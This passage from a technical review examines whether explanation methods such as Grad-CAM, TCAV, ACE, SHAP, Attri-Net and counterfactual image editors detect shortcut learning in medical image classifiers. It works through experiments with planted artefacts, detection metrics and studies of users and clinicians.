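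This strongly supports heatmaps with fine resolution. Grad-CAM's coarse grid can show only roughly where such a small object lies. The averaged map might also help somebody who knew nothing about the square discover it, because there is no reason to expect cancer cells in the same corner of every patch. A chest drain would be harder to discover this way, since its position varies from patient to patient.

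The perfect accuracy makes it very likely that the model used the square, but Hägele and colleagues do not report removing the square to see whether predictions changed. They show a heatmap from an unaffected model for comparison but do not say how much relevance that model assigns to the square when one is present. That figure would help rule out a false alarm, since some heatmaps highlight a conspicuous artefact whatever the model has learned.

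For the third fault, the team left necrosis out of the training data for melanoma. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the full data, using five larger images with one to five necrotic areas each. The model trained without necrosis misclassified large parts of it as cancer. Its heatmaps showed positive relevance, meaning evidence for cancer, in half of the necrotic regions. Its average relevance also varied widely from region to region, while the comparison model's was fairly constant.

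One could detect this error without a heatmap by giving the model patches of pure necrosis and counting how many it calls cancer. The heatmap is more useful when an image contains both tumour and necrosis, as the published example does. "Cancer" is then the right answer for the whole image, and only the heatmap shows that the model relied partly on dead tissue. But the pathologist had already marked the necrotic areas, so the experiment measured relevance in those areas and did not test whether a reader would find the problem unprompted. Hägele and colleagues also note that the approach reveals a missing tissue type only if the model misclassifies it.

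The most encouraging result for finding unknown faults came from a model with no planted shortcut. To check the heatmaps, the pathologist had labelled 8,486 cells across the three cancers, and the team measured how well relevance separated cancer cells from the rest. The melanoma classifier did worse on this test than expected from its accuracy on patches. The team traced the problem to two of its five test images, in which immune cells inside the tumour had slightly positive relevance. Without those two images, the AUROC for recognising cancer cells was 0.94. Immune cells often accompany tumours, so they are a plausible natural shortcut. However, finding this problem took thousands of cell labels, and the team did not test whether the classifier's predictions depended on the immune cells.

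### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

Someone reading a heatmap has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common, which might be a cell's shape, its colour or the texture around it. Concept methods are designed to identify this directly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced one such method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

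TCAV works with example images of a concept that the user supplies. A simple linear classifier learns to separate their activations at some chosen layer from those of random images, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector $v_C$. For each image $x$ of class $k$, TCAV calculates how the class score $h_k$ would change if the activations $f(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

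$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$. If a small step towards the concept raises the cancer score for 150 of 200 cancer images, the TCAV score is 0.75. Any collection of images produces some vector, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

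They also tested TCAV on images for which they could approximately measure how much the network used a concept. The TCAV scores closely followed this measure, but human participants could not work it out from saliency maps. The result supports the case for concept methods but counts against the case for heatmaps.

TCAV can only test concepts that the user thinks of, so it has the same limitation as a test on conflicting cases. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which finds concepts without the user having to propose them. ACE takes images of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, from small patches of texture to whole objects. It passes every segment through a network and groups segments with similar activations, discarding those that fit no group well. Each remaining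 group is a candidate concept, and TCAV scores its importance.

On everyday photographs, ACE found associations that nobody had specified. The most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. People also found ACE's concepts coherent. When 30 participants were asked to pick the odd one out of six image segments, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by people.

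### Concepts and heatmaps on the same skin tissue

Hägele and colleagues expected their conclusions to hold for fine-grained heatmaps in general. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, which applied ACE and Guided Grad-CAM to classifiers of skin cancer tissue. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network. Sauter and colleagues adapted the earlier experiments and considered five faults, though they did not run the one based on the centre of the patch. Their verdicts were as follows:

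| Fault | ACE | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour images sampled half as often | Detectable, possibly misleading | Detectable, possibly misleading |
| Label decided by the patch centre (not run) | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Different scanner and stain for each class | Detectable | Detectable, possibly misleading |
| One tissue type missing from training | Detectable, possibly misleading | Detectable, possibly misleading |
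| Red square on every cancer image | Detectable | Detectable |

ACE shows its concepts as cropped segments, so the viewer cannot see where in the image they came from. Sauter and colleagues therefore concluded that ACE could not reveal a bias towards the centre of the image. For the heatmap, they relied on the earlier result.

The explanation methods succeeded most clearly with the red square. As in the earlier experiment, the classifier labeled every test image correctly. ACE found four significant concepts for cancer, one of them made up entirely of segments showing the square. A pathologist could tell at once that this was not a biological feature. The coarse Grad-CAM map also highlighted the square clearly, while the finer Guided Grad-CAM map marked cells across the image as well.

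However, the TCAV scores did not single out the square. All four cancer concepts had a score of 1.0, because TCAV measures how often a concept raises the cancer score but not by how much. A concept that barely affects the prediction can therefore score as high as one that determines it. The viewer has to recognise the shortcut among the significant concepts, which is easy for a red square and harder for an unfamiliar tissue feature.

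For the scanner fault, all the melanoma images came from one collection and all the images of other skin cancers came from another, with no correction for colour differences. The classifier again reached 100% accuracy. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the lower edge of the images. This was a sign that something was wrong, but it did not help identify the problem, because a difference in staining affects the whole image.

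ACE produced one significant concept for this classifier, and it did not seem to depend on cell shape or texture. Sauter and colleagues found that all the concept's segments came from the same collection and concluded that ACE had identified the fault. However, all the melanomas came from that collection, so segments showing genuine signs of melanoma would have come from it too. The evidence for a staining shortcut therefore comes mainly from how the segments looked to people who already knew about it.

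The closest thing to a control was a classifier trained on the same task after the colours were standardised and randomly varied. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 94.3%. The drop from 100% suggests the correction removed an easy cue. But each class still came from its own collection, so traces of the scanner or staining may have remained.

When the missing tissue was reticular dermis, the deeper layer of the skin, ACE found five concepts for non-cancerous tissue and one for cancer. In the model trained on complete data, it found one for non-cancerous tissue and four for cancer. Two of the biased model's concepts showed collagen from the missing layer, which the model treated as evidence against cancer. That evidence is unreliable because a tumour can be present in the same image. Both models had an AUROC of 1.0, so the score did not reveal the difference.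 Guided Grad-CAM showed more attention to non-cancerous tissue in the biased model, but its map of the unbiased model highlighted the image edges, which could also look like a fault.

Halving the share of tumour images produced a similar shift from cancer concepts towards non-cancer ones. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that the charts for the two faults are hard to tell apart. ACE can therefore suggest that something is wrong with the training data without showing what it is.

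It is also unclear how much the change in sampling harmed the model. The AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.625, but the reported results match a test set of only ten images, six with cancer and four without, and in a set that small a few changed rankings can produce a fall of this size. The change was also not a planted shortcut in the usual sense, because it altered how common the tumour was without making any other feature predict it.

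ACE needed several adjustments to work on tissue. It normally places each segment on a grey background, but the skin classifiers had never seen large grey areas and treated the segment's outline as a sign of cancer. Sauter and colleagues solved this by adding random grey boxes to the training images. This doesn't help someone checking a finished model that was trained without such boxes.

The user also has to choose how many groups ACE should form. Too many groups produce duplicates, and too few mix different features together. Sauter and colleagues chose the number by trial and error and interpreted the results by eye. People who know that a red square is present can adjust the settings until it appears as a separate concept, but somebody looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know which concept should appear. The researchers also found the concepts less intuitive than those in everyday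 photographs, particularly for the missing tissue and the altered sampling.

### Measuring detection as the shortcut gets stronger

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) used two measures instead of judgement by eye in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained models to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from CheXpert. They planted one of three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hid part of the bottom of the image. The artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones.

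A tag was therefore always a reliable sign of an enlarged heart, but its absence was informative only at the higher levels. At 20%, four in five positive images had no tag, so the model still had to learn what an enlarged heart looks like, whereas at 100% the tag alone separated the classes. The test images had the same proportion of artefacts as the training images, and the models' AUROC rose steadily with that proportion, to almost 1 at 100%.

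The first measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the 10% of the image's pixels with the highest scores. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the artefact changed and $T$ is the top tenth of the heatmap, then

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

If a tag covers 2,000 pixels and 1,500 of them are in the top tenth, the score is 0.75. The score doesn't penalise highlighting elsewhere, because the model may also be using the heart. A heatmap with random scores would get about 0.1. If the artefact covered 20% of the image, even a perfect heatmap could score at most 0.5, because only half of the artefact would fit in the top tenth.

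The second measure compares two heatmaps of the same X-ray, one with the artefact and one without it. Sun and colleagues calculated the normalised cross-correlation between them, which is close to 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and near 0 when they are unrelated. If adding the artefact changes the model's prediction, the explanation should change too, so a lower correlation is better when the model is biased. This helps identify methods that produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the model predicts. The measure is not sufficient on its own, because a method that produced random noise each time would also have a low correlation.

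Both measures used only X-rays for which adding or removing the artefact reversed the model's prediction, up to 100 per test. This improves on the tissue experiments because it confirms for each image that the prediction depended on the artefact. Some results at the 100% level are missing because no image met this condition.

Sun and colleagues tested five methods on a standard network, ResNet50: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SHAP, LIME and Gifsplanation. LIME hides regions of the image in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Gifsplanation alters the image to change the prediction and shows the difference. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a heatmap as part of its calculation.

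SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high confounder sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the bright lines. It scores whole regions of the image, and a small tag can fit inside one region, so hiding that region removes the whole shortcut and changes the prediction sharply. A long line crosses many regions, so hiding one leaves most of the line visible and also hides some normal anatomy. Attri-Net draws its map pixel by pixel, and in the published examples it was the only method that showed the lines recognisably.

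The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity scores whether or not the training data had contained the artefact. The models trained without artefacts served as controls, for which the ideal score was supposed to be 0. This standard is flawed because the test included only images in which the artefact reversed the prediction. A control model that changes its prediction when an artefact appears is reacting to the artefact, so an accurate heatmap might highlight it. A fairer test for false alarms would use images in which the artefact leaves the control model's prediction unchanged.

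The formula for confounder sensitivity uses the artefact's exact position, so nobody had to find the artefact by looking at the heatmaps. A high score therefore shows that the heatmap contains information about the artefact's location, but not that a radiologist would notice or understand it. Sun and colleagues called for tests with people as the next step, and the later blinded user study addresses this question.

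### A classifier that produces its own heatmap

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) had introduced Attri-Net earlier the same year in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*. The model first produces a map of the evidence for a disease, then classifies the X-ray from that map alone. This is appealing because the explanation is used to make the prediction rather than estimated afterward.

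For each disease $c$, a generator network produces a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of the disease. Adding the map to the original gives a counterfactual image, $\hat{x} = x + M_c(x)$. A second network learns to tell these edited images from real X-rays without the disease, which pushes the generator to make its edits realistic. Training also penalises large changes, especially in images where the disease is absent. An enlarged heart should therefore produce a map with strong changes, while a normal heart should produce one that is almost blank. The model averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, multiplies each block by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability:

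$$p(y_c \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w^{(c)}_{ij}\, S(M_c(x))_{ij}\Big)$$

where $S$ is the averaging step and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the map by the weights shows how much each area added to the prediction.

Attri-Net explains only its own predictions, and in the 2023 comparison SHAP was explaining a ResNet50, so Attri-Net's good results do not show that it would explain an existing model better than SHAP would. When an artefact was present, SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net also marked signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have made their decisions differently, in which case both explanations could be right.

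Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) extended the test in *Attri-Net* from single images to the whole model. During training, the model learns separate average maps for the positive and negative images of each disease. The researchers placed the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with cardiomegaly, and the text was clearly readable in the average map for positive cases. Its confounder sensitivity was 0.747, so about three quarters of the tag's pixels were in the top tenth. A developer could see the problem from a single picture. As with the averaged heatmaps of tumour patches, this works best when the artefact stays in the same place.

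The team then trained the model with an extra penalty for marking anything outside the central part of the X-ray. The text disappeared from the average map, and confounder sensitivity fell to 0.002. The team took this as a sign that the model depended less on the tag, but the penalty directly rewards maps that avoid the corner, so a low score is expected whether or not the model has stopped using the tag. The generator still receives the whole X-ray, so it could detect the tag and draw stronger evidence over the heart. Comparing the corrected model's predictions with and without the tag would show whether it still uses the tag, but the paper reports no such test.

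The first model's average map for another disease, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), also contained faint traces of the tag, although the team had added it only to X-rays with cardiomegaly. They suggest that the two conditions often occur together, which would make the tag a weak predictor of oedema as well. If so, the map revealed a shortcut that the team had not meant to plant, but the people reading the map already knew what the tag said and where to find it.

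## The case that explanations fail when the user does not know what to look for

The people who read the heatmaps in these experiments had planted the squares and tags themselves, so they knew which images to open and where to look. A developer checking someone else's model knows neither. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They tested whether explanations would reveal such a fault and concluded that the methods they tried can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, but do not reliably reveal one the user doesn't suspect.

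They argue that each method can help only if the user first does certain things. A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, so the user must open an image that contains one or notice something odd in the map of an image that doesn't. The map must also explain the right output, because if the network uses the tag to recognise grade 2 arthritis, a map for another grade may show no sign of it. TCAV scores only the concepts that the user supplies. Methods that rank training images by their influence on a prediction can expose the tag if the user chooses a tagged test image and notices that the top-ranked training images also have tags.

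ACE proposes its own concepts, but its segmentation step can miss the artefact. When Adebayo and colleagues ran this step on images with artefacts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or a blurred background. This is a weakness more than a complete failure, because ACE pools segments from many images, and tags isolated in a quarter of them could still form a recognisable group. The red square that Sauter and colleagues planted did form such a group.

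### The models and the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues trained the bone-age models on 12,282 hand X-rays. They also trained models to grade arthritis on 5,778 knee X-rays and to identify ten dog breeds in photographs. In each task, they tied the hospital tag, the stripes or the blurred background to a single class. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points and used the spurious score to separate biased from control models.

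The study tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, four heatmap methods that had done well in earlier work where the user knew the shortcut in advance. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added, here 50 of them. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

The TCAV concepts were the artefacts and the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. The researchers ranked training examples using influence functions, which estimate how much the error on a test image would change if a given training image were given more weight in training. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers calculated them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the original. The outputs of the two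 models had a correlation of 0.87.

### Three measures of detection

Each of the three main measures is a similarity $s$ between two explanations. Let $x$ be an image without the artefact, $x_{+c}$ the same image with it, and $g$ an ideal explanation that highlights only the artefact. Then

$$\text{known-signal detection} = s\big(E_{\text{biased}}(x_{+c}),\; g\big)$$

$$\text{cause for concern} = s\big(E_{\text{biased}}(x),\; E_{\text{control}}(x)\big)$$

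$$\text{false alarm} = s\big(E_{\text{control}}(x_{+c}),\; E_{\text{biased}}(x_{+c})\big)$$

where $E_{\text{biased}}$ and $E_{\text{control}}$ are the explanations of the two models.

Known-signal detection applies to a user who suspects the tag and opens a tagged image, and a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure applies to a user who sees only clean images. It is high when the biased model's explanations look the same as a control model's, which is bad because the user then can't tell from them that anything is wrong. The false-alarm measure is high when a tagged image produces much the same explanation whether or not the model uses the tag. A variant compares the control model's explanation directly with the ideal one.

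For heatmaps, the similarity is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age were:

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
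|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: control model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

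When the shortcut was a tag, all four methods did reasonably well for a user who knew about it. Guided backpropagation scored highest, although it did poorly in the later comparison by Sun and colleagues. When the shortcut was a blur, known-signal detection dropped to 0.21 or less, so the methods would not have helped much even if the user had suspected the blur.

An experiment at MIT also found that heatmaps can miss a feature the user knows about. *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, from MIT News, describes how Yilun Zhou and colleagues weakened the existing links between images and labels, then added a manipulation such as a watermark, blur or brightness change. A correct heatmap should have placed nearly all its importance on the altered area. None of the methods came close, and most barely reached the 50% expected from a random map.

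When the user tested the artefacts as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the comparison included only parts of the hand, a statistical test found no difference between biased and control models for any artefact. The scores may still have differed, but a user who tests only clinical concepts would have no reason to suspect a shortcut. TCAV seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

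The influence ranking could mislead users in a different way. For a tagged test image, the biased model's most influential training images were more often tagged too, which helps a user who is looking for tags. They were also more often from the same class as the test image, which people normally take as a sign that a model works properly. Because all the tagged training images belonged to one class, a user who checked only the class labels could become more confident in the faulty model.

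### How far the heatmap figures support the conclusion

Most of the cause-for-concern values count against the paper's claim that a biased model's maps look normal. For three of the four methods, the values lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the biased model's maps of clean images looked quite different from the control model's. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits the claim.

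An auditor would not necessarily notice a fault just because the maps differ. The auditor normally has one model and no control to compare it with. Two sound models can also produce different maps because their training started from different random values. In Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, two networks of the same design, trained on the same chest X-rays, produced SmoothGrad maps with an average SSIM of only 0.18 for pneumothorax and 0.27 for pneumonia. A value of 0.39 could therefore be ordinary variation between models.

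This is only a rough baseline, because Arun and colleagues compared raw maps, in which pixels can have positive or negative scores, while the gradient maps in the bone-age experiment used absolute values. The best baseline would be the similarity between pairs of control models from the bone-age experiment. If it were also about 0.37, the maps of clean images would reveal nothing about the tag. If it were 0.7, the maps would contain a clear sign of the fault, though a user might not know how to read it.

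The false-alarm figures are hard to interpret too. For the bone-age tag, the gradient maps scored 0.65 against the ideal map for the biased model and 0.56 for the control. For the dog photographs the order reversed, with 0.71 for the biased model and 0.76 for the control. The control scores may be this high because the maps highlight a tag even when the model ignores it. But SSIM also rises when two maps are blank in the same places, and a map that highlights only a small tag is blank almost everywhere.

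Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the measures on artificial heatmaps whose quality they controlled. In their ideal case, the biased model's map highlighted only a stripe and the control model's map highlighted only the shape in the image. The false-alarm measure should have been low, but it was 0.99, and maps of pure noise scored almost the same. The measure's absolute value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect method and a useless one would score on the same images.

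Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to decide from a single explanation whether it came from a biased model. They used its accuracy as the score, with 50% meaning that the explanations contain no usable information. For each artefact, they trained 100 biased and 100 control models on simple computer-drawn shapes, then used 70 of each to train the classifier and the rest to test it. On one of the two datasets, with a small square as the artefact, the classifier judged every integrated gradients map correctly. These included maps of images that had no square and belonged to classes unconnected with it. The researchers could see no sign in those maps that a person might use. On the other dataset, accuracy for such images was 59%.

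The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut that people could not see. This weakens the claim that explanations of clean images are uninformative, but it is little help to the engineer with the knee X-rays. The classifier had learned from 140 models with known faults, with a separate set for each artefact, so the engineer would already have to suspect the square to train those models.

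### Whether users reject the biased model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, which tests their conclusion more directly. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were as follows, with an asterisk marking the conditions that the paper reports as statistically significant:

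| Explanation | Control model, uninformed | Control model, informed | Biased model, uninformed | Biased model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed users of TCAV rejected the biased model, with a median of 2. One likely reason is that TCAV can score the tag as a named concept.

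The explanations had some effect on the uninformed users. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, their median rating was 4 for the control model and 3 for the biased one, while users who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. The explanations may have made some users hesitate about the biased model, but a rating of 3 is neutral and would probably not stop a hospital from using it. With influence functions, the median was 3 for both models, so this method seems to have made users more cautious in general without helping them find the fault.

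Participants judged a classifier of dog breeds, not X-rays. A hospital tag obviously has nothing to do with a dog's breed, so this shortcut should be easier to recognise than most medical ones. But a radiologist knows what belongs on an X-ray and might notice a strange map that a layperson would accept.

Later work also raises doubts about TCAV, the one method that worked for informed users. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested TCAV on classifiers trained to detect a single clinical feature of skin lesions, such as a network of pigment, so the right answer was known in advance. TCAV identified the trained feature in 11 of 16 classifiers, but in none of the four that used a vision transformer. With the default settings of a widely available software package, TCAV failed for all three classifiers tested.

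They also applied TCAV to a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which left it no real pattern to learn. Its strongest TCAV effect was 83% as large as the typical value for genuine melanoma classifiers, far above the 25% limit set in advance. This conflicts with the earlier impression that TCAV gives few false alarms, and it suggests that a user who suspects the right shortcut may still get the wrong answer about it.

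### Looking at more images and working from a checklist

An auditor can lower the risk of missing an artefact by looking at many images instead of a few. If a share $p$ of the images contains an artefact, a random sample of $n$ images includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For an artefact in 2% of images, the chance is 64% with a sample of 50 and 95% with a sample of 150. In the bone-age experiment, every pre-puberty training image had a tag, so an engineer with access to the training data would soon see one. Auditors who see only clean images are mainly those who receive a model without its training data.

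Some evidence suggests that seeing a series of explanations helps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* measured how well people could predict a model's decisions after studying examples with and without heatmaps. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image all helped significantly for the 2021 study's model trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. No method helped significantly for a harder collection of everyday photographs, where the aim was to understand the model's errors. Predicting a model's decisions is also easier than recognising that the model has a fault, because the user can learn a pattern without judging whether it is legitimate.

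The sampling argument depends on the auditor recognising the artefact as a problem once it appears. Chest drains are common on X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a heatmap that highlights the area around one may look reasonable. A blurred background or a difference between scanners may not be visible.

An auditor who does not know which shortcut a model has learned can work through a checklist of known ones. Using examples collected in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, the auditor could check chest X-rays for drains, left and right markers, and signs of the hospital that took the image. For skin photographs, the list would include surgeons' pen marks. The auditor could then run TCAV on each item or look at heatmaps of images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues advise using the methods this way.

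A checklist of shortcuts covers only those that somebody has already found. *Mask of Truth* points out that biases are often specific to one dataset, so a list drawn from older collections may not fit a new one. A checklist also makes the explanation less important, because once the auditor has named an artefact and labelled the images that show it, a test on conflicting cases gives more direct evidence than a heatmap. Searching the explanations for outliers needs no checklist, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) applies this approach to four medical tasks.

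### Later studies with users and clinicians

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify which attributes of computer-generated images a model relied on. The comparison group saw only a range of images and the model's predictions for them. This group did better than people given concept explanations and about as well as people given counterfactual images, though counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately. The result supports the advice to look at many images, but suggests that the predictions may be more useful than the concepts.

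In a trial across 13 US states, researchers randomised 457 hospital clinicians to see an AI model's predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible effect of adding explanations ranged from a 2.7-point harm to a 7.2-point benefit.

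According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in a model biased by patients' age. Clinicians could therefore see a sign of the fault without having to find the right image, so showing users more heatmaps would not necessarily solve the problem. But the trial measured the accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses and did not test whether they could detect the shortcut. Some may have noticed the strange highlighting without knowing how to correct for it.

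More recent clinical studies have also mostly measured diagnostic performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further increase. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* also found no significant benefit from heatmaps when clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from faces. These results make it less likely that heatmaps are generally easy to use, but the studies did not test shortcut detection.

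*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can be useful even if they cannot reliably detect shortcuts. It cites an experiment in which experts who saw heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. A doctor who overrules a wrong prediction protects that patient even without knowing why the model failed. But the trial with the biased model shows that this protection can be weak when a shortcut causes the errors.

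The physicians who tested *MEDebiaser* (2025), a system for correcting biased image classifiers, were more positive. They reported that its attention maps helped them quickly find images the model had got wrong, and one said that the explanations for such images were "obviously off". This is encouraging, but it relies on self-reports from people using a tool designed to correct bias. Participants in the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) were also told at the start that the models rely on shortcuts, and were asked to mark the irrelevant concepts. Both studies test how well people can repair a model they know to be faulty, which is easier than the engineer's task.

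Doctors consider the harder task important. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) surveyed radiologists at several hospitals, and the senior participants named bias in training data as a primary concern. The survey leaves for future research whether explanations can reveal that bias.

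## The case for editing the image and watching the prediction

The user of a heatmap must still decide whether the highlighted area is a proper basis for a diagnosis. Supporters of counterfactual images prefer a more direct test, based on cause and effect. In their view, a model relies on a chest drain if its prediction would have been different without the drain and with all else the same. They therefore argue that an auditor should change the drain, keep the rest of the image fixed and measure the change in the prediction.

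Comparing groups of patients cannot fully replace editing the image. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* gives the example of pacemakers, which often appear together with text markers. A fall in AUROC on balanced test data doesn't show which of the two the model was using, but erasing only the pacemaker would.

Letting a generator alter an X-ray until the prediction flips doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut beforehand, but somebody has to interpret the result. Editing one named feature gives a number for its effect on the prediction, but this only works for features that somebody has thought of.

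### Changing the image until the prediction flips

The generator looks for the smallest realistic change that produces a different prediction. For an image $x$, a model $f$ and a desired prediction $y'$, it tries to solve

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; x' \in M$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images and $M$ is the set of realistic ones. The last condition matters because a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, can also flip a network's prediction. To keep the result realistic, many methods search inside a generator. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the search adjusts those numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a picture.

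A test on photographs of faces provided the template for checking such methods. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, introduced a method called DiVE and applied it to two smile classifiers. They trained one on celebrity photographs selected so that the men were smiling and the women were not, and the other on unbiased data. DiVE then edited photographs until each classifier changed its prediction, and a separate network judged whether each edited picture showed a man or a woman. If a classifier had learned to use gender, the edits should often change the person's gender.

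| | Biased, edited to "smiling" | Biased, edited to "not smiling" | Control, edited to "smiling" | Control, edited to "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited image shows a man | 89% | 16% | 42% | 44% |
| Edit changed the gender | 22% | 36% | 10% | 7% |

The top row makes the result look stronger than it is. If 89% of the edited images show men but the edit changed the gender in only 22%, at least 67% showed men from the start. The bottom row is more informative and does separate the two classifiers, but it probably understates the bias. The biased classifier depended heavily on gender, since its accuracy differed between men and women by 75 percentage points on smiling faces and 67 on the others. Yet most edits flipped its prediction without changing the gender, so an auditor who looked at only a few edited images could easily have missed the bias.

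Another difficulty is that a generator can change a smile classifier's prediction just by widening the smile, which reveals nothing new. On X-rays, the equivalent would be adding fluid to a lung to raise the score for effusion. The most elaborate version of DiVE divides the generator's internal numbers into groups that act together on the prediction, and changes only one group in each edited image, so it has to try several kinds of change. In a test on a classifier for whether a person looks young, 51% of its edits changed the prediction without altering the person's apparent age, according to the separate network, compared with 5% and 19% for two earlier methods. In another test, where 20 people judged the pictures, its advantage over the better of the earlier methods was much smaller, at 42% to 38%.

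Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, tried the approach on chest X-rays with a method called TraCE. They printed the word PNEUMONIA in the top left corner of every abnormal X-ray and trained a generator and a classifier on the altered images. In the published examples, edits that turned a normal X-ray into an "abnormal" one changed only that corner, and edits in the other direction removed the word without changing the lungs.

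This result is easier to interpret than a heatmap, because a bright patch in the corner might puzzle a developer, while an edit that writes a word there needs little explanation. But the evidence is a few example images, with no count of how often the edit revealed the word. There is also no proper control. When Thiagarajan and colleagues used TraCE on unaltered X-rays, the edits made the lungs cloudier, as real disease would, but the generator in that test had been trained on images without the word, so it could hardly have drawn it.

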